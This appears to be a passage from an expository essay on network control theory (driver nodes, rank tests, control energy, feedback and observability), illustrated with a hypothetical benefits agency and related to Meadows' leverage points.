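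Consider a small benefits agency with five variables: funding, staff, software, backlog and complaints. Funding affects staff and software, both affect the backlog, and the backlog affects complaints. Suppose for now that none of these variables fades by itself.

This network can be matched by hand. Choosing the arrow from funding to staff rules out the arrow from funding to software, which has the same starting point. Choosing the arrow from staff to backlog then rules out the one from software to backlog, which has the same end point. The arrow from backlog to complaints completes the matching. No matching has more than these three arrows, so the agency needs 5 − 3 = 2 driver nodes. They are funding, which no arrow enters, and software, whose only incoming arrow was ruled out. Choosing software over staff at the first step would have made staff the second driver node.

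If parliament now starts to vote the agency more money when complaints rise, this adds an arrow from complaints to funding. A matching can then include the whole loop from funding to staff, backlog, complaints and back to funding. Only software is unmatched, so one input there is enough. The rank test confirms this. An input to software acts first on software, then on the backlog, then on complaints, then on funding, and finally on a mixture of staff and software, which gives five independent columns.

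The new arrow halves the number of inputs required, and funding no longer has to be a driver node. In practice, though, someone who wanted more staff would have to let the software deteriorate until angry claimants pushed parliament to pay for the staff. The theorem guarantees only that such a route exists for almost all link strengths.

### What the counts looked like in real networks

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, from food webs to the Texas power grid. They found that gene regulatory networks needed many driver nodes and social networks needed few. Gene regulatory networks needed separate inputs to roughly 80% of their nodes, and one yeast network needed them for 96.5%, while in a manufacturing company of 77 people, one person was enough. They had expected gene regulation to need few driver nodes, because evolution should have made it easy to control, and thought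 one could argue that social networks would need many.

The number of links at each node explains most of this. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the share of driver nodes hardly changed. In the yeast network it stayed at 96.5%, while a complete reshuffle of the links reduced it to 8.3%. Sparse networks with a few heavily linked hubs need many more driver nodes than dense networks with evenly spread links. In large, dense random networks, the share falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, so it is less than 1% at ten links.

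Liu and colleagues also worked out a formula that predicts the share from the distribution of links, without computing a matching. Zhao and Zhou (2019), in *Controllability and maximum matchings of complex networks*, found that the formula holds only if incoming and outgoing links have the same distribution. Otherwise it overestimates the size of the matching, making a network look easier to control than it is. This matters for organisations in which a few people give instructions to many. Zhao and Zhou's own formula covers networks where the two distributions differ.

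Driver nodes also tend not to be hubs. One likely reason is that a variable with many incoming arrows is usually matched by one of them. A reformer who targeted the best-connected people in an organisation would therefore often put inputs where this kind of control doesn't require them.

Most networks had few or no links whose loss would raise the number of driver nodes. Lou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability*, looked instead for the wiring that keeps a network easiest to control as nodes are lost. They removed the nodes of four- to six-node networks in every possible order. The best networks were always ones in which all nodes had almost equal numbers of incoming and outgoing links. They have not proved that this holds in general, but adjusting larger networks in this direction also improved them.

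The result for the manufacturing company is hard to take at face value, because it implies that one of its 77 people could bring all the others into any combination of states. Nepusz and Vicsek (2011), in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks*, attribute such low figures to two-way links, which make up 75–80% of the connections in these organisations. Two people who influence each other form a small loop in which each is matched to the other, so neither needs an input of their own.

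Many of the earlier results reversed when Nepusz and Vicsek changed one assumption and attached the state variables to the links instead of the nodes, so that a person can tell different things to different colleagues. In their model, a driver node sets what it sends along each of its outgoing links. Apart from rare special cases, the driver nodes are those with more outgoing than incoming links.

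| Network | Nodes | Driver nodes, states on nodes | Driver nodes, states on links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 96.5% | 3.4% |
| Ownership of US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% | 16.0% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% | 40.3% |
| Consulting company | 46 | 4.3% | 52.2% |
| Manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% | 59.7% |

In the second model, the manufacturing company needs 46 driver nodes instead of one. Hubs also become useful, because they can treat each neighbour differently. The mathematics is sound for both models, so someone has to decide whether a manager broadcasts one message or sends many, and they can't tell from a map of who talks to whom.

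### How much one variable can steer

A count of driver nodes gives little information about what someone can control through a single variable. For that case, *Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) defines a node's control centrality as the rank of the controllability matrix when only that node receives an input, again for almost all link strengths. This rank is the number of independent dimensions of the state space that the node can steer. In a network of N nodes, a score of N means the node can control the whole network, and a score of 1 means it can control only itself.

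In a network with no loops, a node's score equals its layer, counted up from the bottom layer of nodes with no outgoing arrows. In the benefits agency, before parliament began responding to complaints, complaints scored 1, the backlog 2, staff and software 3 each, and funding 4. After parliament began responding, staff and software each scored 5, while complaints, the backlog and funding each scored 4.

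So an input to funding, where most people would start, never controls the whole system. It can't set staff and software independently, because both depend only on funding. Control centrality counts the dimensions an input can control, whether or not anyone cares about them. Someone who cares only about the backlog loses nothing, since an input to funding can still bring the backlog to any level.

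A hub that points to many otherwise isolated nodes scores 2, however many followers it has, because it can put any one follower into any state but can't set two of them independently. The manufacturing company again stood out among the real networks because a large share of its employees could each control the whole network. In the ownership network of US corporations, even the most powerful company could steer only about 1% of the network's dimensions.

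The same research suggests a way to make a network harder to control without a map of it. The method is to pick nodes at random and, for each one, remove a node that points to it. In most of the networks this did more damage than removing random nodes, because a node usually has at least as much control as the nodes it points to. The method did not work on the manufacturing company, whose network was too densely linked.

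### Does one input control everything?

The most damaging objection to the driver counts is that the method behind them usually leaves out fading. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, point out that the method treats each node as holding its value until another node changes it, except where the data include an arrow from a node to itself. Real nodes rarely hold their values this way. Proteins break down, neurons return to resting activity, and in the benefits agency, staff resign and software goes out of date.

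Adding a fading term to every variable gives each one an arrow to itself. No two of these arrows share a starting point or an end point, so together they match the whole network, and the formula gives N_D = 1 regardless of the other links. By this calculation, the yeast network needs one input instead of more than 4,000.

Cowan and colleagues also prove the result without matching, by an argument that extends the two-office example to any number of offices. They connect one input to every node, set all the links between nodes to zero, and give each node a different rate of fading. This system passes the rank test, just as the two offices do when a differs from b. By Lin's theorem, if one choice of strengths passes, almost all do, including those with the links restored.

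Cowan and colleagues add a point about stability that seems to me hard to answer. The diagonal entries of A have the same sum as its eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether disturbances grow or die out. If nothing fades and no node reinforces itself, that sum is zero, so disturbances can't all die out. A network without fading therefore can't settle down by itself after a shock, although many natural systems do. Cowan and colleagues concede that ignoring fading may be reasonable for control over periods too short for it to matter.

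"One input" means one independent signal, which may have to enter the network at many places. The signal must go to enough nodes for every other node to lie downstream of at least one of them. If 1,000 offices have no influence on each other, it must go to all 1,000. Cowan and colleagues consider the one-input conclusion true but neither reasonable nor practical, and take it as a reason to distrust structural controllability as a guide to real networks. They would rather know whether a system is almost uncontrollable.

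Two of the researchers behind the original method replied in Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability*. Lin's theorem assumes that all the non-zero numbers are independent of each other, and rates of fading often aren't, because similar things fade in similar ways. Suppose that every node has the same self-term w, which is negative for fading. The matrix A becomes A + wI, where I is the identity matrix, and the second block of the rank test becomes

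(A + wI)B = AB + wB

The extra part, wB, is only a multiple of columns already in the matrix, and the same happens in every later block. The rank and the number of driver nodes are therefore the same as without fading. Two offices with equal rates and no links between them need two driver nodes.

When some nodes share a rate and others don't, the number of driver nodes depends largely on how many nodes have the most common rate. Zhao and colleagues gave a growing share of nodes in random networks the same rate of fading and left the rest without any. The number of driver nodes fell until half the nodes faded, then rose, returning to its starting value when all of them did. With several rates, the number was lowest when each rate was equally common. Different rates make a network easier to control because one signal can then affect different nodes differently.

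When people make the decisions, no two benefits offices respond at exactly the same speed. If an agency installs the same AI system with the same settings in every office, the offices' response rates could become nearly identical, and a common budget would lose what ability it had to move one office relative to another. This is an inference from the mathematics, as Zhao and colleagues did not study such an agency. It suggests that equal rates are not always the unlikely coincidence that structural controllability assumes.

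The reply's defence of the original counts works only for networks whose nodes all fade at exactly the same rate or not at all. If the rates differ even in the tenth decimal place, they count as different in the rank test and one input is enough, as Cowan and colleagues maintain. The modeller decides whether to call two nearly equal rates the same, and for the yeast network that decision can change the answer from one input to thousands.

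## What does a passed rank test leave unsettled?

Two benefits offices whose response rates differ only in the tenth decimal place pass the rank test, so in principle a single budget can steer them to different levels. The test doesn't show how much money that would take, how soon it would work or whether the result would last.

### Control energy and the Gramian

Control theorists usually measure the effort of steering by control energy, the squared input added up over time:

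E = ∫ ‖u(t)‖² dt

Because energy is calculated by squaring the input, concentrated pushes count for more. Two units of extra spending for one year count as 4, while one unit a year for two years counts as 2. Liu and Barabási note that the right measure of effort depends on the application. A rocket's fuel use, for instance, is proportional to its thrust, not to the square of its thrust. In a social system, "energy" is only a name for effort. Squaring seems reasonable for a budget, where sudden large changes are hard to arrange, but a treasury that cared only about total spending would rate the two plans equally.

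The least energy that reaches a given state depends on the controllability Gramian, the matrix

W = ∫ e^(Aτ) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀτ) dτ

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the integral runs over the time available. The exponential again carries each push forward in time, so W adds up how strongly pushes at different moments move the state in each direction. W has an inverse exactly when the system passes the rank test. The least energy that takes the system from rest to a state x is then

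E = xᵀ W⁻¹ x

In a system with two state variables, the states that one unit of control energy can reach fill an ellipse. Passing the rank test means only that this ellipse has some width in every direction, though it may be very thin.

### Pulling two offices apart

Suppose the two offices lose extra capacity at rates a and b per year and the official has unlimited time. The Gramian then has the rows (1/2a, 1/(a + b)) and (1/(a + b), 1/2b). Raising both offices by one unit costs

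E = 2(a + b)

and raising the first while lowering the second by one unit costs

E = 2(a + b) [(a + b)² + 4ab] / (a − b)²

| Response rates | Rank | Raise both offices | Raise one, lower the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 2 | 4.2 | about 3,700 |
| 1 and 1.01 | 2 | 4.0 | about 325,000 |
| 1 and 1.0000000001 | 2 | 4.0 | about 3 × 10²¹ |

The second formula divides by the square of a − b, so the control effort grows roughly a hundredfold each time this difference shrinks by a factor of ten. The rank test shows only whether the difference is zero.

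With rates of 1 and 1.1, the cheapest plan is already absurd. Spending rises to 39 units a year above normal, then falls to 88 below normal in the last six months. Both offices grow to about 30 units above normal before one finishes one unit above and the other one unit below. If each office had its own budget, the same result would cost 4.2.

Shorter deadlines increase the energy required. The official who must pull the offices apart within a year needs about 14,000 instead of 3,700, and within six months about 65,000. Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) worked out in *Controlling complex networks* how this energy depends on time when a single node receives the input. For short deadlines, the energy in the easiest direction is inversely proportional to the time allowed. In the hardest direction, it falls far more steeply as the time increases. In one network of 20 nodes, it fell with roughly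 the 36th power of the time, so halving a short deadline would multiply the energy by about 70 billion.

Yan and colleagues also found that nodes with similar positions in a network take more effort to steer independently, as the two offices do. A hub is therefore a poor choice of driver, because its signal travels fast but affects many nodes in much the same way. The same problem could arise in an agency that runs one AI system everywhere, even if small differences in caseload let the agency pass the rank test.

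### Detours and errors

In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) generated random networks, mostly of 100 nodes, that pass the rank test with a single input, and tried to steer them to a target state. They numerically calculated the input that required the least energy and counted a run as a success if the network ended within a millionth of a unit of its target. With few inputs, every run failed. The success rate jumped from almost zero to almost one when around 20% of the nodes received inputs.

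The routes were also very indirect. With inputs to 15% of the nodes, the path to a target a hundredth of a unit away was about 100,000 units long. The manager who controls a backlog through hiring can't avoid detours either. While she has more caseworkers than usual, the backlog falls. To make it slightly larger than it is now and end with the same staff, she has to cut staff below the usual level, wait for claims to build up, and then rehire. The same holds for any variable without its own input, because it moves only in the direction the other variables push it. Detours matter for social systems because the route may leave the region where the linear model is valid, even if both ends lie inside it.

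Sun and Motter found that more precise arithmetic would barely help in large networks, because sensitivity to errors grows exponentially as inputs are removed, while extra precision reduces the errors only in proportion to the added precision.

A real agency's errors are much larger than a computer's rounding errors. Suppose the official follows the least-effort plan for rates of 1 and 1.1, but the first office's true rate is 1.05. The plan was meant to leave that office one unit above its usual level, but this 5% error in one rate leaves it slightly below that level.

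### Larger networks

*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives an example of how the energy needed for control grows with the size of a network. In a chain of n nodes, only the first node has an input, and each node passes half of what it receives to the next. The chain passes the rank test at any length. But moving the last node by one unit takes a push of 2ⁿ⁻¹ at the first node, and the energy is the square of that, 4ⁿ⁻¹. For ten nodes, the energy is 262,144.

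They also proved a bound for a broad class of networks, those in which disturbances die out and any two linked nodes affect each other equally. If K of the n nodes have inputs and λ is the share of the slowest-fading disturbance that survives each time step, the hardest state at unit distance needs an energy of at least

(1 − λ²) / λ^(2(n/K − 1))

with n/K rounded up. For 100 nodes and λ = 0.9, this gives over 200 million with one input. With ten inputs the bound is only about 1.3, though the true cost may be higher. To keep the energy constant as such a network grows, the number of inputs has to grow in proportion, whereas the rank test is usually satisfied with one.

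This exponential growth isn't universal. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, describe rings of nodes that a single input can control with bounded energy, however large the ring, provided influence travels around it much more strongly in one direction than in the other. But *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that most of the real networks tested were structurally controllable yet needed enormous energy, which rose exponentially with the length of the longest chain leading from an input.

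Shortening those chains greatly reduces the energy needed for control. Ballotta and colleagues report that in brain networks of 90 regions, input to one region was enough for structural controllability once isolated regions were removed, but the energy needed varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. Inputs to about 10% of the regions, placed so that every other region was one link away from an input, needed about as little energy as inputs to all 90. These placements included both hubs and poorly connected regions, because the hubs mostly linked to each other.

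Pasqualetti and colleagues offer another way to limit the energy that control requires, for networks made of loosely connected clusters. If the nodes on the borders between clusters have inputs and each cluster is controllable by itself, the energy depends on the clusters and the strength of the links between them, and need not grow with the size of the whole network. This resembles an agency with regional managers who handle their own offices and tell each other what is coming. In tests on a power grid, a network of co-authors and a model of an epidemic, placing inputs at the borders took less energy than placing them at random.

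### Reaching a state and holding it

Controllability promises that the system will pass through the target at some moment. It doesn't promise that the system can stay there. To hold a state, the official needs an input that cancels all further change, so that

Ax + Bu = 0

For the two offices this means a x₁ = u and b x₂ = u. If a = 1 and b = 1.1, constant extra spending of one unit a year eventually leaves the offices 1 and 0.91 units above normal, which is the lasting effect of the spending. Other amounts of spending scale both numbers by the same factor, so the official can hold only states in which the two offices' changes are in this proportion.

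The official can't hold one office up and the other down. When the official reaches that state, at a cost of 3,700, the gap between the offices is two units and closing at 2.1 units a year. Spending can't slow this, because it affects both offices equally. With a hundred offices, each with a different rate, a single budget could in principle produce every combination of capacities, but it could hold only those along a single line.

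The manager with the backlog is better off because nothing in her model fades. She can bring the backlog to any level, return to the usual staff and leave it there. She can't keep extra staff and a steady backlog at the same time, because the extra staff keep clearing claims. Both examples pass the rank test, but which of their states can last depends on the rest of the model.

A nonlinear system can have several stable states, so a large temporary push may move it from one to another, where it stays without further intervention. A linear model with one equilibrium leaves this out.

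### Limits on the inputs

The rank test also places no limit on the size or sign of inputs. Suppose the official can set spending at most one unit a year above or below normal. The gap between the two offices can then never exceed 1/a − 1/b, which is 0.09 units. A gap of two units would require a range of at least 22 units a year on either side of normal.

Now suppose that parliament protects the usual budget, so spending can rise above it but never fall below. If both offices start at their usual capacity, neither can drop below it. The second also can't end up with more extra capacity than the first, because its gains fade faster. The official can no longer reach most of the possible states, even though A, B and the rank are unchanged.

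Many social inputs are one-sided in this way. Pasqualetti and colleagues mention vaccination as a way to control an epidemic, but the number of people vaccinated can't be negative. A government can also publish a document more easily than it can make people forget it.

### Linear rankings and nonlinear networks

So far we have assumed that the linear model is correct. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) tested whether linear control identifies the right nodes when the system is nonlinear. They used nonlinear models of 43 real networks of plants and pollinators that could collapse suddenly. After a collapse, they held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance and measured how much conditions had to improve before all the species recovered. The less improvement was needed, the higher they ranked that species. For the linear ranking,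 they used only the network's connections and counted how often each species appeared in the smallest sets of driver nodes (one network had about 10¹² such sets). The two rankings were negatively correlated in most networks, because well-connected species did most for recovery and poorly connected ones were more often drivers. In a yeast gene network, several genes that could not restore the system appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets. This is strong evidence against treating frequent drivers as the most influential nodes. It is weaker evidence against linear models in general, because Jiang and Lai did not derive their linear model from the nonlinear equations, and a node can be a frequent driver simply because other nodes can't control it.

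### What control theorists can reply

A control theorist could fairly answer that these limits are already known. Kalman's definition of *controllability* doesn't measure difficulty, and graded measures have existed for decades. *Networkcontrology* (2015) cites a controllability index that Friedland published in 1975. Engineers also rarely use the minimum-energy input as calculated in advance. Liu and Barabási explain that it is very sensitive to noise and that feedback is more robust. Feedback would correct much of the damage from a misjudged response rate, but it can't keep a system in a state that no input can maintain.

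The control energy required also falls when only some variables matter. If the official wants one more unit in the first office and doesn't mind what happens in the second, the energy is 2. If the second must finish exactly at its usual level, the energy is 882. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) reports the same pattern in large networks, where the energy falls exponentially as the number of targeted nodes falls. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) builds on this by scoring possible interventions according to their effect on chosen outputs, so it requires control of only those outputs.

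Other new measures describe how evenly control is spread. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) applies several of them to brain networks, including the participation ratio. This ratio runs from 1, when the inputs can effectively move the system in only one direction, to n, when all directions are equally easy. For the two offices with rates of 1 and 1.1, it is 1.001, which describes the official's position much better than a rank of 2. *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) uses another kind of score, which assumes an input at every node and divides a fixed amount of influence among them to show where to intervene and how strongly.

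The trace of the Gramian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a popular graded measure and easy to maximise, but it can mislead. The two offices score 0.95 with rates of 1 and 1.1. They score higher, 1.0, when the rates are equal, even though the budget then can't steer them separately. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that maximising the trace doesn't guarantee controllability and often places inputs badly for the targets that are hardest to reach. Someone still has to decide whether the worst case, the average or a particular outcome matters.

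The rank test is most useful when a system fails it. An official whose two offices respond at the same rate can stop looking for a spending plan that separates them and ask for a second budget. But this conclusion depends on how accurate the linear model is. A parked car fails the test because, in the linear model, its wheels can't move it sideways, yet drivers still get into parking spaces by going back and forth while turning the wheel.

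## Can the twelve places be restated in control terms?

One way to connect the two traditions is to treat a leverage point as a driver node, a variable through which someone could control the system. *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts* (2025) looks for leverage points among such variables in its study of regime shifts, which are large, abrupt and lasting changes in a system. A leverage point in this sense is a place to attach an input, which most of Meadows' twelve places are not.

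Restating Meadows's list takes one more equation, y = Cx, where y is what people measure and C shows how each measurement depends on the state x.

| Place on the list | Closest counterpart in the model | Can a change here alter the rank? |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Numbers | Entries of A, or the level of an input | Only at special values |
| 11. Buffers | Entries of A that set how fast a stock turns over | Only at special values |
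| 10. Physical structure | Which entries of A are zero | Yes |
| 9. Delays | Extra state variables between cause and effect | Yes, and the rank needed for a pass changes too |
| 8. Negative loops | Eigenvalues | Not if the loop runs through an input people hold |
| 7. Positive loops | Eigenvalues | Not if the loop runs through an input people hold |
| 6. Information flows | C, and which measurements each decision rule uses | Not if the rule acts through an input people hold |
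| 5. Rules | Columns of B, limits on u, and who holds each input | Yes for the columns, no for the limits |
| 4. Self-organisation | Changes to A, B and the list of state variables | Yes, but each new model needs a new test |
| 3. Goals | A target, or an objective that determines the decision rule | Only if others pursue the goal with inputs of their own |
| 2. Paradigms | The choice of which model to write | A different model has a different test |
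| 1. Transcending paradigms | None | Not applicable |

### Numbers, stocks and wiring

The looseness of the bath plug is an entry of A. A tax rate is harder to place, because a government can change it from year to year, which makes it more like an input. But revenue is the rate multiplied by income, which is a state variable, and the term Bu cannot include such a product. Modellers get around this by considering only incomes close to one level, where an extra percentage point brings in a roughly fixed sum and the rate can be treated as an ordinary input.

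Most of what a controller does with u in a social system, such as setting budgets, thresholds and staffing levels, would count for Meadows as adjusting numbers, the weakest place on her list. The rank test shows how much of the system's state people could steer by adjusting numbers alone.

Buffers also translate into entries of A. If 10 litres a minute pass through a tub that holds 100 litres, 10% of the water leaves each minute. In a tub that holds 200 litres, only 5% leaves, so the larger tub responds more slowly. But a linear model has no lower limits, so it cannot represent the fact that a shop's stock stops falling once the shelf is empty.

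A modeller can represent a delay by dividing the pipe between boiler and tub into sections, each passing its water to the next. Every section adds a state variable. An exact delay would need infinitely many, since the temperature at each point along the pipe affects what comes out later.

Restating physical structure in control terms loses a distinction that Meadows makes. A road between two towns and a rumour that travels between them are both nonzero entries of the matrix A, but she ranks physical structure tenth and information sixth, largely because roads are harder to change.

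### Why feedback leaves the rank unchanged

Suppose the benefits office hands its hiring to an AI system that follows a fixed rule, and the manager can add a correction v of her own. Then u = −Kx + v, where K holds the numbers in the rule, and the system becomes

x' = (A − BK)x + Bv

Two lines are enough to show what this does to the rank test:

(A − BK)B = AB − B(KB)

(A − BK)²B = A²B − (combinations of the columns of AB and B)

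In the first line, B(KB) is a combination of B's columns, so subtracting it from AB doesn't change the space that the columns of B and AB span together. The same holds for each later block, so the rank stays the same. Braslavsky's *Lecture 17* states this as a theorem for systems with one input, and Chen writes in his lecture notes that it also holds for nonlinear feedback and for feedback from measurements alone.

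For example, measure the backlog in units of what one caseworker clears in a week, so that x₁' = u and x₂' = −x₁. In one office, the AI system hires two people a week for every 100 units of excess backlog and lets extra staff go at a rate of 30% a week:

u = −0.3 x₁ + 0.02 x₂ + v

In another office, the AI system treats a backlog as a sign of poor performance. It cuts four caseworkers a week for every 100 units:

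u = −0.3 x₁ − 0.04 x₂ + v

In the first office, the eigenvalues are −0.1 and −0.2, so an excess backlog eventually shrinks by about 10% a week. In the second, they are 0.1 and −0.4, and the backlog doubles about every seven weeks. Yet the determinant in the rank test is −1 for both, as it was before either office had a rule, so the test gives the same result for a well-governed office and a badly governed one with the same inputs.

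A control theorist could fairly reply that the test is meant to show whether good governance is possible. A system is controllable exactly when feedback can place its eigenvalues anywhere, provided complex ones come in conjugate pairs. In one of Braslavsky's examples, a suitable rule moves the eigenvalues from 4 and −2 to −1 ± 2i, which turns a runaway system into one whose swings die out. Such a rule needs measurements or good estimates of every state variable. Controllability also lets someone write a disastrous rule.

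With a single input, the rank test reveals almost nothing about a system except its size. *A Local Parametrization of the State-Feedback Matrices in the Pole Assignment Problem* (2025) restates a standard result that feedback and changes of variables can turn one controllable system into another exactly when both have the same controllability indices, which list how many independent directions each input contributes. With one input, the list is just the number n. So the hiring office is equivalent in this sense to two offices that share a budget and respond at different rates, even though the two offices are far harder to steer.

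The theorem holds only while the manager can still add v. If the AI system takes over hiring completely and nobody can correct it, she has no input and the rank is zero. If she can set only the backlog target, the rank stays the same, because the target acts through the same column of B. But she needs a larger input for the same effect. In the well-governed office, she must lower the target by 50 units to get one extra hire a week.

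A new link can change the rank if it enters at a variable that no existing input acts on directly. In the five-variable benefits agency, an input to software could steer three dimensions. After parliament began to fund the agency in response to complaints, the same input could steer all five. The new link entered at funding, which the software input does not act on directly. If someone had already held inputs to both software and funding, the link would have left the rank at five.

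### Who sees what and who may act

Control theorists have a separate rank test for information. A system is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out the whole state from the measurements y. Feedback can destroy this property, as Braslavsky shows with the system

x₁' = x₁ + 2x₂

x₂' = 3x₁ + x₂ + u

Suppose an overseer sees only y = x₁ + 2x₂. At first, she can recover both variables from y and its rate of change. Now someone introduces the rule u = r − 3x₁ − x₂, where r is a target that people set. The second equation becomes x₂' = r, and so

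y' = y + 2r

The change in y now depends only on y and r, so she can no longer separate x₁ from x₂, even though her figures and the reach of the inputs are the same as before. An AI system's decision rule could hide part of an institution's condition in the same way. The rule must have exact numbers to hide it completely, but one that comes close would still leave her with estimates too sensitive to error to be useful.

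Information can also be available only to someone who can't act on it. Suppose a backlog grows by itself at rate a. An auditor can see it but has no budget, and the manager who controls the budget never sees the auditor's figures. Together they can measure and influence the whole system, so it passes the ordinary tests of controllability and observability. But no feedback rule available to either of them can change the growth rate. Control theorists call an eigenvalue like this a fixed mode. *A Class of LTI Distributed Observers for LTI Plants* (2014) describes fixed modes as the decentralised counterpart of uncontrollable or unobservable ones, and gives a rank condition for finding them.

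*Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (2017) proves that, for any assignment of measurements to controllers, giving linear rules memory doesn't let them move an eigenvalue they couldn't move without it. Sending the auditor's figures to the manager would remove the fixed mode without changing A or B. This is almost exactly what Meadows means when she says that information can create a loop where none existed.

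Rules in Meadows's sense determine which columns the input matrix B has, how large each input may be, and who controls it. For Chin and colleagues, control is always relative to who has it and at what level, which B alone doesn't record. If a law moves the hiring decision from a manager to a contractor, B stays the same for the two of them together but loses a column for the manager alone.

Incentives translate into control terms differently because the people who respond to them choose their own actions. *An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (2010) treats a price as the input and the outcome the designer wants as the target. The designer watches how the players respond and adjusts the price.

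### Where goals enter

The matrix [B, AB, …] contains no goal, which is a serious omission for a social system. A goal may appear in the model as a target, or as an objective from which someone calculates K, but the matrix's rank is the same for every K. Chin and colleagues base their definition of control on goals partly because engineering definitions assume physical interventions, which a schoolteacher or a governing party may not have.

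Goals do affect the rank when other decision-makers hold inputs of their own. Suppose two offices share a central budget and both lose extra capacity at rate a. The budget can't pull them apart. Now give each office an AI manager that controls local overtime w and tries to minimise

∫ (q x² + w²) dt

where q is the importance it attaches to keeping capacity x at its usual level. If the managers take no account of what the central budget will do, the best rule for each makes capacity return to normal at the rate

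√(a² + q)

If a = 1 and both managers have q = 0, both rates are 1 and the rank is 1. Giving the second manager q = 3 raises its rate to 2, and the budget can now steer the offices separately. If both managers have q = 3, both rates are 2 and the rank falls back to 1. These changes in rank don't contradict the theorem about feedback, because the managers act through inputs that the central official doesn't control.

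Guo, Ji and Liu (2022), in *The topology in the game controllability of multiagent systems*, study a general version in which a regulator moves first and each agent then chooses its own input to minimise its own cost. The agents settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its choice alone. The regulator's rank test applies to an enlarged matrix that includes the weights in the agents' cost functions. With ten agents and one variable each, this matrix has 121 rows instead of 11. *Exact Controllability for Mean-Field Type Linear Game-Based Control Systems* (2023) also treats the regulator as controlling the system that results once the agents have reached equilibrium.

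When AI systems control some of the inputs, their objectives help determine what people can achieve with the remaining inputs. The calculation assumes that someone can write those objectives down and that the systems pursue them consistently. These are strong assumptions for current AI systems.

### Baez's assessment

In *Learning from Nature with System Dynamics* (Azimuth, April 2026), the mathematician John Baez sorted Meadows' places by how much theory exists for each. He used the nine places from her flip chart, so buffers, delays and self-organisation have no separate entries.

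He thinks a useful quantitative theory already exists for parameters and both kinds of feedback loop. Researchers can find loops, predict how the system will respond when one becomes stronger, and estimate parameters from data. He counts the work on which nodes have the most control over a network as part of this theory.

Less is known about material flows and information flows, where the relevant change is to add or remove a link. Baez points to Mason's 1953 formula for how signals pass through a network of loops, results on the limits of added feedback, and studies of how food webs rewire. But he thinks a general theory of which structural changes would transform a network in a chosen way is still at an early stage.

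He suggests that new mathematics for building networks from smaller parts may help. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of it. Its framework lets a modeller join a model of vaccination to a model of disease spread by declaring which variables are the same, or compare two diagrams to see whether one contains the other. This makes a structural change precise enough for a computer to carry out, but it doesn't identify which change would improve the system.

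Baez's last group consists of rules, power over the rules, goals and paradigms. He says that none of these appears in system dynamics diagrams, and he finds them harder to define precisely. Some of them can still be represented mathematically. Fixed modes capture part of what rules do, and the models with a regulator and agents include goals explicitly. Neither body of theory covers power over the rules, which would mean the ability to decide who gets which columns of B.

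### Models that change their own structure

Self-organisation is the hardest of the remaining places to fit into a fixed model. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, contrasts two equations:

dx/dt = F(x; θ)

dx/dt = F(x; P(t))

In the first model, the modeller chooses the variables, the parameters θ and the form of the interactions before the simulation starts. Such a model can oscillate, collapse or behave chaotically, but a new institution can appear only if the modeller has included it as a possibility. In the second, P(t) is the population of lasting structures that the system has produced so far, which affect what happens next. For example, a welfare programme creates agencies, reporting requirements and groups of beneficiaries, which limit later reforms. In a market, widespread trend-following opens niches for traders who bet against the trend.

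Adler proposes a simple mechanism for this. Patterns form through random encounters, last for a while and disappear. Those that last longer become more common, so they take part in more of the encounters that produce new patterns. In a simulation with symbols, a few long-lived patterns came to dominate the population. The population stayed much more varied when all patterns had the same lifetime. Adler accepts that the simulation demonstrates selection but not unlimited novelty or a growing set of state variables, and he calls the second equation schematic.

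His more practical suggestion is to add a new structure to an ordinary stock and flow model and see whether it disappears, coexists with the existing structures or reorganises the whole model. An agency could use this to study what might happen if all claimants acquired AI agents that file appeals, but only if someone had already thought of that possibility.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) approach the problem from biology. They distinguish changes in a model's numbers, changes in the graph of which variables depend on which, and changes in the list of variables itself. Equations with a fixed state remain useful, they argue, as long as the variables, rules and boundaries do not change. They also propose measuring how fast a system reorganises by counting new links between sensing and action over a period. A link counts only if it is new, appears reliably in repeated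 trials, depends on changes that the system maintains itself, and expands or reorganises what the system can viably do. This would quantify Meadows' fourth place. They present the measure as a starting point for experiments, and its requirements suit cells better than ministries, where nobody can run matched trials.

### Vague places and places outside the model

A sceptic could argue that the upper places are hard to translate because Meadows never said exactly what they are. Her goals range from a thermostat setting to Reagan's view of government, and two analysts might well disagree about whether a reform changed a rule or a goal. Her defenders can answer that these places are real but that a fixed model leaves them out. The theorem about feedback partly supports the defenders. The two hiring rules lead to opposite results, but the rank test gives the same result for both, so a place that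 doesn't show up in the test may still matter, though the theorem doesn't show how much.

The sceptic's complaint is also weaker when someone describes a particular case of information, rules or goals. The auditor's missing figures and the AI managers' values of q are as exact as any tax rate. The general categories stay vague, but people who want to change one institution can work without them.

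Self-organisation can be only partly restated in control terms. A modeller can represent any particular change of structure, but not a general capacity for unforeseen changes. Even a simulation that invents new structures needs a fixed way of representing them and fixed rules for combining them, as Adler acknowledges. It is therefore a larger fixed model, which will always leave something out.

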